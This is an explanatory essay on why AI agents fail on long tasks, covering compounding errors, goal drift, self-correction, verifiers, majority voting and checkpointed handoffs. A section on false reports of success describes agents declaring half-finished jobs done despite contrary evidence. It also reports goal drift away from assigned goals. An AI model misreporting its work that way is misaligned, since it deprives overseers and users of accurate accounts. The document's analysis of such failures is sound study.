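If errors were independent and equally likely at every step, an agent that gets each step right with probability p would complete n steps with probability p^n. That probability falls most at the first step and less with each further one. An agent that moves one block correctly 90 percent of the time would move three in a row correctly 73 percent of the time. By contrast, Wang, Bai and colleagues give the example of a robot agent that reliably moves one block but fails completely when a task needs three moves in sequence.

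Each step gets harder as the task grows, but earlier mistakes may not be the reason. Longer tasks also need longer plans, and planning errors were among the main causes of failure. An AI judge attributed 72.5 percent of failures to events during the run, including bad planning, misread instructions, trouble with the environment and accumulated mistakes. It attributed the other 27.5 percent to weaknesses such as forgetting and false assumptions. The judge agreed well with a human expert on 40 failed runs, but these categories don't isolate the effect of earlier errors.

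Failures also tend to start early. Wang, Wen and colleagues had an AI annotator trace 95 failed runs back to the first error that contributed to the failure, which came 18 percent of the way through the median run. This is weaker evidence than it seems that early errors cause later ones. If every run had three or four errors at random points, the first would come 16 to 21 percent of the way through the median run, even if none of them caused another.

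Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, survey 1,547 papers on long tasks and conclude that independent compounding is "a useful null model" rather than an established law. They think runs tend either to stay sound or to derail. Their main example is Vending-Bench, a 2025 simulation in which an agent runs a vending-machine business, sometimes for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs. But every model had some runs that went badly wrong, for instance after it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, and models rarely recovered. These breakdowns weren't clearly connected to the context filling up, so length alone doesn't explain them.

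Chen and colleagues cite evidence that coding agents often fail after finding the right part of a program, so failures are concentrated at one stage instead of spread evenly. They also cite *Strained Coherence* (2026), which looked for moments when a coding agent notes a conflict in its own reasoning and continues anyway. In 44 runs by a Qwen model, those with such a moment failed 47 percentage points more often than those without. The difference was not statistically significant in 43 runs by a Gemma model. The moment also typically came more than four-fifths of the way through a run, when it may have been a symptom of failure already under way. The idea that runs either stay sound or derail fits Vending-Bench well, but it needs testing on newer models and other kinds of work.

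### Drift from the assigned goal

An agent can also carry out each step competently but gradually stop pursuing the goal it was given. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measured how far agents' behaviour moved from a neutral baseline over more than 100,000 tokens of context. The agents received a goal, then either faced competing goals or had to pursue a different goal for a while as a means to the first. All of them drifted more when the task required them to adapt over a long period and when the environment pushed them towards another goal. Deeper into the context, they also became more prone to continuing patterns in their own past behaviour, which contributed to the drift. This effect resembles self-conditioning, but it involves the agent's goals rather than its sums.

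Sometimes an agent stops paying attention to an instruction that is still in its context. In one HORIZON example, a shopping agent filters for new products but, after a lot of browsing, puts a refurbished one in the basket. In other cases the instruction is lost when the agent summarises its history, which many agents do when it gets too long. A rule that has not come up yet looks irrelevant to the task until the agent breaks it, and Chen and colleagues describe research showing that such summaries can drop safety rules.

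Repeating the instructions doesn't always help. When Serval restated the rules before every record, Qwen3-8B's first mistake in flagging repeated codes came within 25 steps in all eight runs, far sooner than without the reminders.

Goal drift is a problem for any estimate based on step accuracy, because an agent that has switched goals may perform every step correctly for its new goal. A test of individual steps would then not detect the change.

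### When the formula is too gloomy and when it is too hopeful

The formula is too hopeful when p comes from short tests and the error rate rises with length. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) models the error rate at step d as

ε(d) = ε₀ + γd/L

where ε₀ is the starting error rate, γ sets how fast errors increase, and L is the number of steps over which the model can still make good use of its earlier work. When errors are rare, the chance of n flawless steps is then roughly

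e^(−ε₀n − γn²/2L)

The n² term eventually dominates, so success falls faster than exponentially. Suppose an agent starts with an error rate of 0.1 percent, which rises by a hundredth of a percentage point at every step. Extrapolating from a short test would give a 50 percent horizon of 693 steps, but the actual horizon is about 108. Halving the starting error rate extends it only to 113, while halving the rate of increase extends it to 148. This weakens the optimistic argument that small gains in step accuracy produce much longer horizons, because the gains have to last into the later parts of a run.

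A steep rise in errors isn't inevitable. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had a model compute an MD5 checksum through 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier ones. One wrong digit along the way would have made the checksum wrong. They present the result as evidence against the pessimistic estimate that an agent completes a task of n steps with probability p^n, where p is its chance of getting each step right.

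The formula p^n underestimates the chance of a flawless run when p is an average over long runs in which errors cluster. If an agent errs 1 percent of the time after a correct step and 50 percent of the time after an error, its average error rate is about 2 percent, and p^n gives a 14 percent chance of 100 flawless steps. The actual chance is 37 percent, because many of the errors occur in runs that already contained one.

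The same clustering is harmful when a mistake doesn't ruin the work. The agent in Miranda's model of recovery had a 10 percent chance of recovering at each step and was on course 91 percent of the time. If its own mistakes in the context cut that chance to 2 percent, it would be on course only 67 percent of the time.

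## How well agents find and repair their own mistakes

An agent that repairs most of its mistakes can get through far more steps than p^n predicts. To repair a mistake, it has to notice that something is wrong, find the step that caused it, and fix that step before it does lasting damage. It also has to leave correct work alone, since an agent that keeps revising will sometimes replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

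To repair an error, an agent must notice it, locate it and fix it, and a weakness at any stage limits how many errors it repairs. An agent that succeeds 80 percent of the time at each stage repairs only about 51 percent of its errors. To repair 90 percent, it would have to succeed about 96.5 percent of the time at each stage.

### What repair does to the horizon

Suppose an agent gets each step wrong with probability e and checks every step as soon as it finishes. The check repairs a wrong step with probability c and spoils a correct one with probability f. The chance that a step is wrong after the check is

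e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

The error rate that remains after checking replaces the original error rate in the horizon formula. The formula still assumes that steps are independent and that a single remaining error makes the run fail. The table uses an error rate of 1 percent before checking.

| Errors repaired (c) | Correct steps spoiled (f) | 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | 69 steps |
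| 50 percent | none | 138 steps |
| 90 percent | none | 693 steps |
| 99 percent | none | 6,931 steps |
| 90 percent | 0.1 percent | 348 steps |
| 90 percent | 0.5 percent | 116 steps |
| 99 percent | 0.5 percent | 137 steps |
| 90 percent | 1 percent | 63 steps |

Repairing 90 percent of errors has the same effect as making a tenth as many. But f, the share of correct steps that the check spoils, applies to the 99 percent of steps that were already right, so even a small value shortens the horizon sharply. If the check spoils one correct step in 200, the horizon falls from 693 steps to 116, and raising the repair rate to 99 percent increases it only to 137.

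Checking does more harm than good once f exceeds ec/(1 − e), which is about 0.9 percent in this example. For an agent that errs on one step in a thousand, the limit is 0.09 percent. More accurate agents therefore need more careful checks, because checking that helps a weak agent can do more harm than good when a strong agent uses it.

The error rate in this model excludes repairs, but METR's horizons already include them. Multiplying a measured 40-hour horizon by ten to account for self-correction would therefore count the same repairs twice.

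### Finding the error in a recorded run

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models notice and locate errors. It contains 1,000 runs by five models, ranging from a small Qwen model to GPT-5. The 200 tasks involved answering questions from Wikipedia, researching on the web, calling software tools and serving customers. Human experts labelled each of the 8,509 steps as correct, wrong or neutral (reasonable but of little use). After a mistake, they labelled every step that depended on it as wrong, until the agent corrected the mistake or moved on to something unrelated.

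Twenty models then read the runs and tried to reproduce the labels. The table gives the results for some of them.

| Model | Step labels matched | First error located |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 81.6 percent | 65.8 percent |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 78.3 percent | 55.0 percent |
| Kimi-K2.5, with reasoning | 75.9 percent | 62.4 percent |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 71.0 percent | 57.5 percent |
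| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 70.1 percent | 58.3 percent |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 68.5 percent | 52.0 percent |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.3 percent | 37.5 percent |

The best model failed to correctly identify the first error in about a third of runs. The score somewhat overstates how well models locate errors, because they also get credit for finding no errors in an error-free run. Locating the first error is harder than labelling steps because one early mistake can make many later steps wrong, and a model may recognise the later errors without tracing them to their cause.

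Some of the shortfall comes from the labels. Two experts working separately agreed on 89 percent of steps. Other annotators relabelled 100 of the runs without seeing any model's suggestions. Their labels matched the originals on 84 percent of steps, only slightly more than the best model's did across the full set.

This test was easier than live self-correction in one respect, because the models could see the whole run, including the consequences of each step. An agent partway through its work can't see what comes next, and it may still hold the misunderstanding that caused its error. The test was harder in another respect, because the models could only read, while a working agent can run a program or look something up. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested, and training can improve the skill. After Fan and colleagues used 800 of the runs for reinforcement learning, a model's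 accuracy on the steps of the other 200 rose from 55 to 75 percent.

The strongest proprietary model and the strongest open one both erred mostly by marking incorrect steps as correct. In the repair model, this bias lowers c, because the agent would leave many of its errors in place, but it also helps keep f low, because the agent would do little damage to its sound work.

Some errors are also easier to notice than others. In the Wikipedia and web research tasks, many runs went wrong at the first step, often because the agent wrote an invalid tool call, which usually produces an error message. In customer service, the first error tended to come later, often when the agent broke a company rule or misread a new request. A booking system may accept a change that breaks company policy, giving the agent no sign of its mistake.

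### Successful runs that contain errors

The same labels are direct evidence against the premise that one error ruins a run. Between 4 and 14 percent of the steps in successful runs were wrong, depending on the kind of task. Successful customer-service runs averaged 12.6 steps, 8 percent of them wrong, or about one wrong step per run. The agents must have repaired these errors, or the errors didn't affect the result, but the figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

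In failed runs, between 32 and 65 percent of steps were wrong. Fan and colleagues conclude that runs fail because local mistakes accumulate, not because of a single wrong action. Their labelling rule makes this hard to confirm, because it also counts every later step that depends on an unrepaired mistake as wrong. A run with ten wrong steps could contain ten separate mistakes or only one.

### How long an agent has to notice

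An agent working on a math problem can usually go back and try again, though this takes some time. Fan and colleagues point out that mistakes in tool use are harder to undo, since an agent can't take back an email it has sent and may be unable to restore a file it has deleted.

An agent's chance of repairing an error depends on how long the error stays reversible. Suppose an agent has a 10 percent chance of noticing and fixing an error at each later step. It repairs 41 percent of its errors if the damage becomes permanent after five steps, and 88 percent if it becomes permanent after 20. With an error rate of 1 percent per step and no false alarms, the longer window would raise its 50 percent horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time) from 117 steps to 570, although the agent is no better at noticing errors.

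People who deploy agents can lengthen the horizon without a better model by delaying the point at which an agent's actions become permanent. They can have the agent save emails as drafts, move files to a recycling bin before deleting them, and work on a copy of a database. The delay helps only if something reveals the error in the meantime.

### Outside feedback and reflection

Outside feedback, such as a compiler error, a failed test or a step rejected by a proof checker, gives an agent new information about its mistakes. Without it, the agent has to reread and reconsider its work using only the information it already had, and a model that misread an instruction the first time may well misread it again.

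If 30 percent of an agent's errors come from misunderstandings it still holds, and rereading never exposes those errors, then reflection can repair at most 70 percent of the total. With an error rate of 1 percent per step, the 50 percent horizon then can't exceed 231 steps. Each extra check also risks introducing an error into work that was correct.

In 2023, researchers reported that language models could not reliably improve their own reasoning by reviewing it without outside help. That result is now mostly of historical interest as a measure of what models can do, because the models of the time had not gone through the reinforcement learning that can now reward a model for correcting itself. Still, the July 2026 survey by Chen and colleagues draws the broader conclusion that self-correction doesn't reliably improve reasoning without outside grounding, and treats it as one of the most consequential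 in the field.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. The reasoning models in Sinha and colleagues' running-sum test and the models that Nam and colleagues trained on planted mistakes coped better with earlier errors, but neither study showed that models could reliably go back and repair them.

Serval's bookkeeping experiment shows how outside information can help an agent correct a mistake. Qwen3-8B returned to the right count only when Serval gave it that count. A larger model, or one allowed to reason, might have noticed the jump of ten in its own record.

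Feedback also has to reach the agent in a form it can use. Chen and colleagues distinguish the model from its harness, another word for scaffold, which includes the logic for retrying and recovering from failures. They report that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness, and that the harness often limits task length. An agent's chance of repairing a mistake therefore depends on the whole system, and testing the model alone can't measure it.

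### What tests miss

A verifier helps an agent correct only the errors that the verifier can detect. A proof checker is close to ideal because it accepts a proof only if every step is valid, regardless of how many failed attempts came before. The remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't express what the mathematician meant. A software test suite is a weaker check because it covers a limited number of cases and usually doesn't measure whether other people could maintain the code.

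METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real programming jobs from two large open-source projects. The agent couldn't see the tests that the projects' developers had written for each job, and its code passed them 38 percent of the time. METR then reviewed 15 submissions by hand, including four that had passed, and judged that none could be added to the project without changes. The four that passed needed an average of 26 minutes of further work, on jobs that had taken the original developers 1.3 hours on average. One of the four still had a fault in its main function that the tests had missed.

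Fourteen of the 15 submissions also lacked adequate tests of their own, so much of the agent's work went unchecked. An agent can get outside feedback by writing tests and running its code against them, but those tests can contain the same misunderstandings as the code. If the agent wrongly thinks a discount applies before tax, its code will probably still pass its tests.

The sample was small, the scaffold was basic, and these two projects have higher standards than most. Newer agents do better, but the gap remains. In March 2026, METR found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the recent ag、submissions that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. Chen and colleagues also cite research that attributes a substantial share of reported successes on SWE-bench to weak tests or to models having seen the solutions in training. An agent that stops as soon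 as the tests pass will therefore often stop too early.

### False reports of success

Chen and colleagues count "declaring a half-finished job done" among the typical failures of agents on long tasks. Sometimes the agent has misjudged its work, perhaps because a weak test passed. At other times it reports that the job is done despite contrary evidence it already has, such as an error message earlier in the run.

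A false report hinders self-correction more than an ordinary mistake does. If the run ends with the report, the agent has no further chance to notice the error. If the project continues, the report becomes part of the record the agent works from. In a later session, the agent may read only a summary that lists the database migration as complete, so it will have no reason to check the database.

Suppose an agent succeeds at 80 percent of the stages of a project and reports those successes. It fails at the other 20 percent but reports success on three-quarters of them. Someone who relies on its reports will see a success rate of 95 percent, and about one in six of the reported successes will be false.

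Suppose the project has ten stages, failures are random, and the agent redoes a stage whenever it reports that it has failed. Each stage it accepts then has an 84 percent chance of being sound, and all ten are sound 18 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent if it never redid anything. If it reported every failure, it could keep trying until all ten stages were sound. Most of the possible benefit of self-correction is lost because the agent reports three-quarters of its failures as successes.

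Asking the agent how sure it is may not help much, because most models' confidence ratings did poorly in Rabanser and colleagues' tests. The tendency in *AgentProcessBench* to mark wrong steps as correct is another reason for doubt. A program that inspects the result directly is more dependable, when one is available. It can confirm that a file exists or that a refund went through, but it has much more trouble confirming that a market report considered all the relevant evidence.

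Measuring only step accuracy can also overstate how useful an agent is if it stops early. Qwen3-4B, the smallest of the five models in *AgentProcessBench*, completed the fewest tasks but had a relatively high share of correct steps, because it tended to give up on hard tasks before making many more mistakes.

### Work where feedback is slow or unclear

In many kinds of work, no program can check whether the agent has done well, and a person may not know for months. The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues at METR includes AI research tasks of this kind. Newsroom America describes two of them in its summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*.

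In one exercise, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to the summary, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also says METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Both statements can be true if METR's bar is lower than the standard its staff would require before using an evaluation. In that case, the models would be close to competent at the task and improving quickly, but still producing nothing an expert would use.

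In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Without a verifier, an agent has to judge its own arguments, and a model that is bad at judging arguments is likely to keep its own bad ones. Similarly, an agent designing an evaluation has to recognise a useless design before it can improve it.

METR's tests of individual models show a similar divide. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. An agent that chooses the wrong measure gets no error message, and its score can keep improving, which makes it look as though the agent is on the right track.

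In November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. METR based this judgment mainly on information from Anthropic and on the model's performance in Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR (2026) had also used the speedrun in its September tests of Opus 5.5, alongside a set of rated conceptual arguments. An agent can measure whether a change has helped in the speedrun, but there is no comparable measurement for a conceptual argument.

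Training may widen the divide, because reinforcement learning can reward a model for repairing its mistakes only if there is a way to tell that the final result is better. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers, and warned that tasks whose answers are harder to check may not have sped up as much. METR's *Research Update* suggested that using AI models as judges could extend this training to less clear-cut work. But a judge that tends to overlook errors would also reward agents for leaving them in.

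Agents may still learn judgement. In its 2025 review, METR saw agents make decent but incomplete progress on goals that tests don't measure, such as documentation, and thought these abilities might be improving about as fast as those that tests do measure, from a lower starting point. The rise in scores for evaluation design fits that view, but one year of results on one task is weak evidence. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish.

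Most long projects involve both coding that tests can check and decisions that require judgement. Suppose an agent errs on 1 percent of steps, and nine in ten of those errors are coding errors that tests can expose, while the rest are errors of judgement. If it repairs 90 percent of the coding errors and 10 percent of the errors of judgement without introducing new errors, its 50 percent horizon is 385 steps, and half of the remaining errors are errors of judgement. Even if it used tests to find and repair every coding error, its horizon would only double, to 770 steps.

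## Retries, voting and checkpoints

An agent that overlooks its own mistakes can still be part of a reliable process. The process can run the agent several times and compare the answers, or check each piece of work and redo any that fails. Both methods work only under certain conditions, most of which were known long before AI agents existed.

### Von Neumann's unreliable machines

John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, asked how a machine could compute correctly if each of its components sometimes failed. His basic component takes three inputs and outputs the majority value. If it malfunctions with probability ε and each input is wrong with probability η, the output can in general be wrong with a probability as high as ε + 3η. Errors then build up with every layer of components, much as they do over the steps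 of an agent's run.

His remedy was to feed the same data to three identical machines and accept the majority's result. If the machines fail independently, two or more of them are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³, which is 0.7 percent when η is 5 percent. The component that takes the vote can also malfunction, so the final error rate is

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

If the machine votes again at every layer and each component's failure rate, ε, is below one-sixth, the error rate settles above ε. With components that fail 8 percent of the time, it settles at about 11 percent. If ε is one-sixth or more, errors arise faster than votes remove them, and the output ends up no better than a coin flip.

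Von Neumann could prove that this works for any machine only if its components fail less than 0.73 percent of the time. *Tight Limits on Nonlocality from Nontrivial Communication Complexity* (2018) recounts how later researchers used better circuits to close the gap between that figure and the actual limit. *Maximum Error Modeling for Fault-Tolerant Computation using Maximum a posteriori (MAP) Hypothesis* (2009) gives the limit for three-input components as a failure rate of one-sixth. It also traces triple modular redundancy, which takes the majority output of three copies of a unit, to von Neumann's model.

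His first design tripled the number of components for each extra layer, so a calculation 160 layers deep would have needed more components than there are electrons in the universe. A second design replaced each wire with a bundle of wires carrying the same signal. With components that fail 0.5 percent of the time, a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would have needed bundles of 14,000 wires to average eight hours between errors. At that size, a small increase in redundancy greatly improves reliability. Making the bundles 25 percent larger would have made the computer 1,600 times more reliable.

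Von Neumann called his assumption of a constant error rate unrealistic. He also warned that errors had to stay randomly spread through each bundle, because otherwise it was possible that "the machine remembers its mistakes" and keeps repeating them. An agent can likewise keep repeating a mistake when its context contains a wrong result.

### Ten stages, each passed half the time

When a verifier can tell whether work is correct, a process can redo whatever fails. Suppose a project has ten stages, and an agent has a 50% chance of getting each one right on any attempt. Its chance of completing all ten without a failure is 1 in 1,024.

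If the agent goes back to the beginning after each failure, let E(n) be the average number of stage attempts it needs to pass n stages in a row. It first has to pass n − 1 in a row, which takes E(n − 1) attempts, and then makes one more. Half the time that attempt fails and everything starts again. So

E(n) = E(n − 1) + 1 + E(n)/2

which gives E(n) = 2(E(n − 1) + 1). The first stage takes two attempts on average, two in a row take six, three take 14, and ten take 2,046.

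If the agent instead saves its work at a checkpoint after every stage that passes, it never repeats a finished stage. Each stage takes two attempts on average, so all ten stages take an average of 20 attempts.

| Procedure | Average stage attempts |
|---|---|
| Check only the finished project, and redo all of it after a failure | 10,240 |
| Check every stage, and go back to the beginning after a failure | 2,046 |
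| Check every stage, save it if it passes, and redo it if it fails | 20 |

The agent is equally unreliable in all three rows. Saving finished stages cuts the work about a hundredfold.

This assumes a perfect verifier. If the verifier instead misses 5 percent of failures, then of every 1,000 attempts at a stage, it accepts all 500 sound ones and 25 of the 500 failures. An accepted stage is therefore sound with probability 500/525, or 95.2 percent, and all ten stages are sound only about 61 percent of the time. For a 99 percent chance that all ten are sound, the verifier could miss only about one failure in 1,000.

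A better agent also helps, because it gives the verifier fewer failures to miss. If the agent passes each stage 90 percent of the time, all ten stages end up sound 95 percent of the time with the same verifier. Rejecting good work does much less harm than accepting bad work. If the original verifier also rejected one sound stage in ten, the project would need about two more attempts, and the chance of ten sound stages would fall from 61 percent to 58 percent.

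Retries are dangerous when the agent can't do a stage at all. It will keep failing until the verifier wrongly accepts its work, which takes 20 attempts on average, and the process will then save the bad work and move on. A limit on retries reduces this risk. An agent with an even chance of succeeding on each attempt fails five times in a row only 3 percent of the time, so after five failures it makes sense to stop and ask for help.

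### Voting by a margin

Where no verifier exists, a process can compare several attempts at the same step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that does this at every step. It splits a task into the smallest possible steps and gives each one to fresh agents that see only what they need for that step. It discards any response that is suspiciously long or in the wrong format, and accepts the first answer to lead every other by k votes.

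To see how reliable the vote is, suppose each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes agree with one another, which is the worst case. When the right answer wins, it has k + j votes and the wrong answer has j. Any particular sequence of those votes has probability

p^(k+j) × (1 − p)^j

Changing every right vote to a wrong one, and every wrong vote to a right one, gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins. Its probability is p^j × (1 − p)^(k+j). The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second, whatever j is. Since every sequence that ends in a right decision has a mirror image of this kind, the odds of a right decision are (p/(1 − p))^k, and its probability is

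p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

A task of s steps goes perfectly with this probability raised to the power s.

At 99 percent accuracy per vote, the odds of a right decision are 99 to 1 with a single vote. They rise to about 970,000 to 1 with a margin of 3, meaning that voting continues until one answer leads by 3 votes, and to about 96 million to 1 with a margin of 4. Over 1,048,575 steps, the length of the task that MAKER solved, a margin of 3 gives a 34 percent chance of no errors and a margin of 4 gives about 99 percent. The average number of votes per step is about k/(2p − 1), where k is the margin and p is the accuracy of a single vote, so the larger margin requires only a third more votes. Each extra vote in the margin allows a task about 99 times as long at the same overall reliability.

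| Accuracy of one vote | Margin for at least a 90 percent chance of 1,048,575 clean steps | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 40 | 200 |
| 90 percent | 8 | 10 |
| 99 percent | 4 | 4.1 |
| 99.9 percent | 3 | 3 |

The same formula shows that voting reduces accuracy when most votes agree on a wrong answer. If p is 40 percent and the wrong votes agree, a margin of 3 reduces the chance of a right decision to 23 percent, and larger margins reduce it further.

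Voting also needs fewer attempts when the steps are small. Two answers agree only if they match exactly, and long answers seldom do. An agent that is 99 percent accurate per step would produce an error-free block of 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts, so voting on whole blocks would require a very large number of attempts.

### The million-step run

Meyerson and colleagues tested MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), the lab's own summary, recounts an Apple study in which advanced reasoning models failed completely beyond about eight disks, or 255 moves.

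Each agent received the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and had to return the next move and the resulting position. The team first measured several models on random steps. Small models without special reasoning training did about as well as more advanced ones, and error rates didn't rise noticeably with the number of disks. The team chose GPT-4.1 mini and a margin of 3. The model's error rate was around one in 1,000 for responses of normal length. With that margin, it would have about a 99.9 percent chance of a perfect run if errors were independent.

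MAKER made every move correctly. It needed at least three responses per step, which took more than 3.1 million calls to the model. GPT-4.1 mini had by far the lowest projected cost among the proprietary models, and choosing it saved thousands of dollars. An open model, gpt-oss-20b, would have been cheaper still, but the team found its hosting service less dependable.

Errors were not fully independent, although in a trial of 10,000 random steps, no step went wrong in both of two runs. If errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two steps of the full puzzle. The team found many more such steps when it counted very long responses and repaired badly formatted ones. Once a response passed about 700 tokens, its error rate rose to around 10 percent, usually because the model's reasoning had become muddled and repetitive. Discarding these long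 responses barely changed the average error rate, but it removed many of the cases where both votes were wrong.

One step needed 18 votes, far more than any other. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues published, the model read the list of disks on one peg backwards and moved disk 13 instead of disk 2. These answers agreed on the move but gave different resulting positions, so they counted as separate candidates and split the votes for the wrong move. The right answer won, and its lead kept growing when the team drew more samples. But if the model had given one wrong answer more often than the right one, more votes would have made the error more certain, and a single such step in a million would have ruined the solution.

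### When redundancy works

MAKER's task suited it unusually well because each prompt contained a complete strategy. The rule was to move the smallest disk clockwise on every other turn, and otherwise to make the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. A short program could follow the same rule. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to test execution, and Cognizant describes the result as "flawless execution of a known plan".

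Most long projects don't come with such a plan. Someone has to decide the steps, and an agent that carries out every step correctly can still fail if the plan is bad. In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues let agents vote on how to divide up a multiplication problem as well as on the answers. The system solved every five-digit problem and 95 percent of six-digit ones, though multiplication is far more orderly than most office work. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) cites research in which an expert's way of dividing up a task raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5, while automated systems for organising several agents failed the same task. It also cites a study in which adding agents cut performance on sequential planning by up to 70 percent.

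Independence between votes is just as important. Suppose several copies of a model attempt the same step, and with some probability ρ they all share one outcome, right or wrong. If each copy fails with probability ε, even an unlimited number of votes can't bring the error rate below ρε. Anchan and Sen give an illustrative case with a failure rate of 5.5 percent and a correlation of 0.12, where the floor is about 0.7 percent. That's a large improvement for a single step, but the chance of getting 100 such steps right is only about 52 percent. With a different pattern of shared failures, the same correlation could put the floor as high as 3.1 percent.

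*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) uses the term "confabulation consensus" for the problem of agents with the same training converging on the same wrong answer, often by similar reasoning. Most of GPT-6 Astra's failures on business tasks were on tasks it could rarely do, so a majority of its runs on them would usually be wrong. Using different models helps only if they have different weaknesses.

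A verifier can share the agent's weaknesses too. Suppose an agent errs on 1 percent of steps, and a second model catches 90 percent of the errors and triggers one retry for each. The error rate falls to about 0.11 percent. If half the errors come from weaknesses both models share, and the second model misses all of those, it catches only 45 percent of errors and the rate falls only to about 0.55 percent. A test suite or a proof checker is less likely to share a model's misunderstandings, unless the agent wrote the tests or the statement to be proved. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes MAKER's voting, which relies on random differences between samples, from checks that follow fixed logical rules. Agreement between samples is evidence that an answer is right, but it doesn't settle the question as a valid proof does.

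Retrying also requires a way back to the saved state. In the ten-stage project, the agent makes about ten failed attempts before it finishes. If 5 percent of failures cause permanent damage, such as paying the wrong supplier, the chance of finishing without it is 61 percent, the same as with a verifier that misses 5 percent of failures. Voting has an advantage here because agents can vote on a proposed payment before anyone sends it. But this works only if the agents can judge the action in advance. When they have to act to find out what happens, as in a negotiation with a customer, they may not get a second attempt.

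Cost depends mainly on who or what does the checking. Suppose each of the ten stages would take a person 40 hours, and checking one attempt takes 8 hours. Twenty attempts then need 160 hours of checking, compared with 400 hours for a person to do the whole project. That may be worthwhile, but the agent is no longer working unsupervised. If a test suite can check a stage in a few minutes, the employer can afford hundreds of attempts.

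### Do fresh agents start at a disadvantage?

Checkpoints and handoffs may backfire if an agent's hazard rate falls as it works. An agent that has survived the first 40 hours of a project would then be less likely to fail in the next hour than one that has just started, so handing the next stage to a fresh agent would bring back the high initial hazard rate.

The effect could be large. An agent with a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours and a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6 would succeed about 6 percent of the time if it worked straight through a 400-hour project. Ten fresh agents, each doing a 40-hour stage, would all succeed only 0.1 percent of the time. With a constant hazard rate, both figures would be 0.1 percent.

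Even on these assumptions, the objection applies only when nobody checks the stages. If one agent does the whole project and a verifier checks it at the end, success takes about 16 attempts, or roughly 6,300 hours of work measured in human time. With fresh agents and a perfect verifier after each stage, it takes 20 single-stage attempts of 40 hours each, or 800 hours. The objection still applies to projects whose parts can't be judged until the whole is finished.

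It also assumes that the hazard rate falls because the agent gains something during the run. If the rate instead falls because the tasks are a mix of easy and hard ones, an agent that is still running probably has an easy task, and a fresh agent would find the rest of that task just as easy.

In the earlier collection, half the tasks have a half-life of 100 hours and half have one of 10 hours, so agents succeed at 56 percent of 20-hour tasks on average. Raising 0.56 to the fourth power suggests that four fresh agents would complete an 80-hour project in four stages about 10 percent of the time. But if all four stages have the same half-life, the true figure is 29 percent, the same as for a single agent. The first calculation is wrong because it treats each stage as a new draw from the whole collection.

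Zhao's comparisons of repeated runs support the mixture explanation over a hazard rate that falls during a task, and some of them suggest a rising rate. If the rate rises because the context fills up or accumulates old mistakes, fresh agents have an advantage. Anchan and Sen measured this directly on a task in which one model reconciled a ledger of transactions. They estimated how fast a single agent got worse and how much reliability was lost at each handoff, and used these estimates to predict that a chain of fresh agents, each handling five transactions, would do better from about ten transactions onwards. The chain did better at all three lengths they tested (20, 50 and 100 transactions), and its success rate was always within nine percentage points of the prediction.

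Handoffs still lose information, because a fresh agent knows only what its predecessor wrote down. With illustrative numbers, Anchan and Sen show how to balance this loss against the harm from a long context. In their example, a fresh agent errs on about 1 percent of transactions, a single agent's error rate climbs to 19 percent by the hundredth, and each handoff costs about a 2 percent chance of failure. The best number of steps per agent is then roughly

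√(2h/r)

where h is the cost of a handoff and r is the amount by which the error rate rises with each step. (Both are in logarithmic units, which are close to ordinary probabilities when errors are rare.) With h at 0.02 and r at 0.002, the formula gives between four and five transactions.

With these numbers, a single agent has about a one in 49,000 chance of completing a ledger of 100 transactions perfectly. Handing over after every transaction raises the chance to 5 percent, and handing over after every five raises it to 16 percent. If the error rate didn't rise, handoffs would only lower the chance of a perfect result, and a single agent should do the whole ledger.

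The objection is therefore strongest for work where an agent learns as it goes and can't easily write down what it has learned. An agent that has spent days tracking down a fault in an unfamiliar program may know which explanations it has ruled out and why. A new agent with a one-page summary might spend its first day ruling them out again. In the Towers of Hanoi, by contrast, the previous move and the current position are all the next agent needs to know.

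## Human error and human correction as a comparison

A common reply to the argument that small errors compound is that people make mistakes every day and still do the same job for decades, so a worker can be useful for years without a near-zero error rate. This reply doesn't address who corrects the mistakes. If people mostly catch their own, a capable agent might do the same, but if colleagues, procedures and auditors catch them, an unsupervised agent would not have that help.

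### How often people make errors

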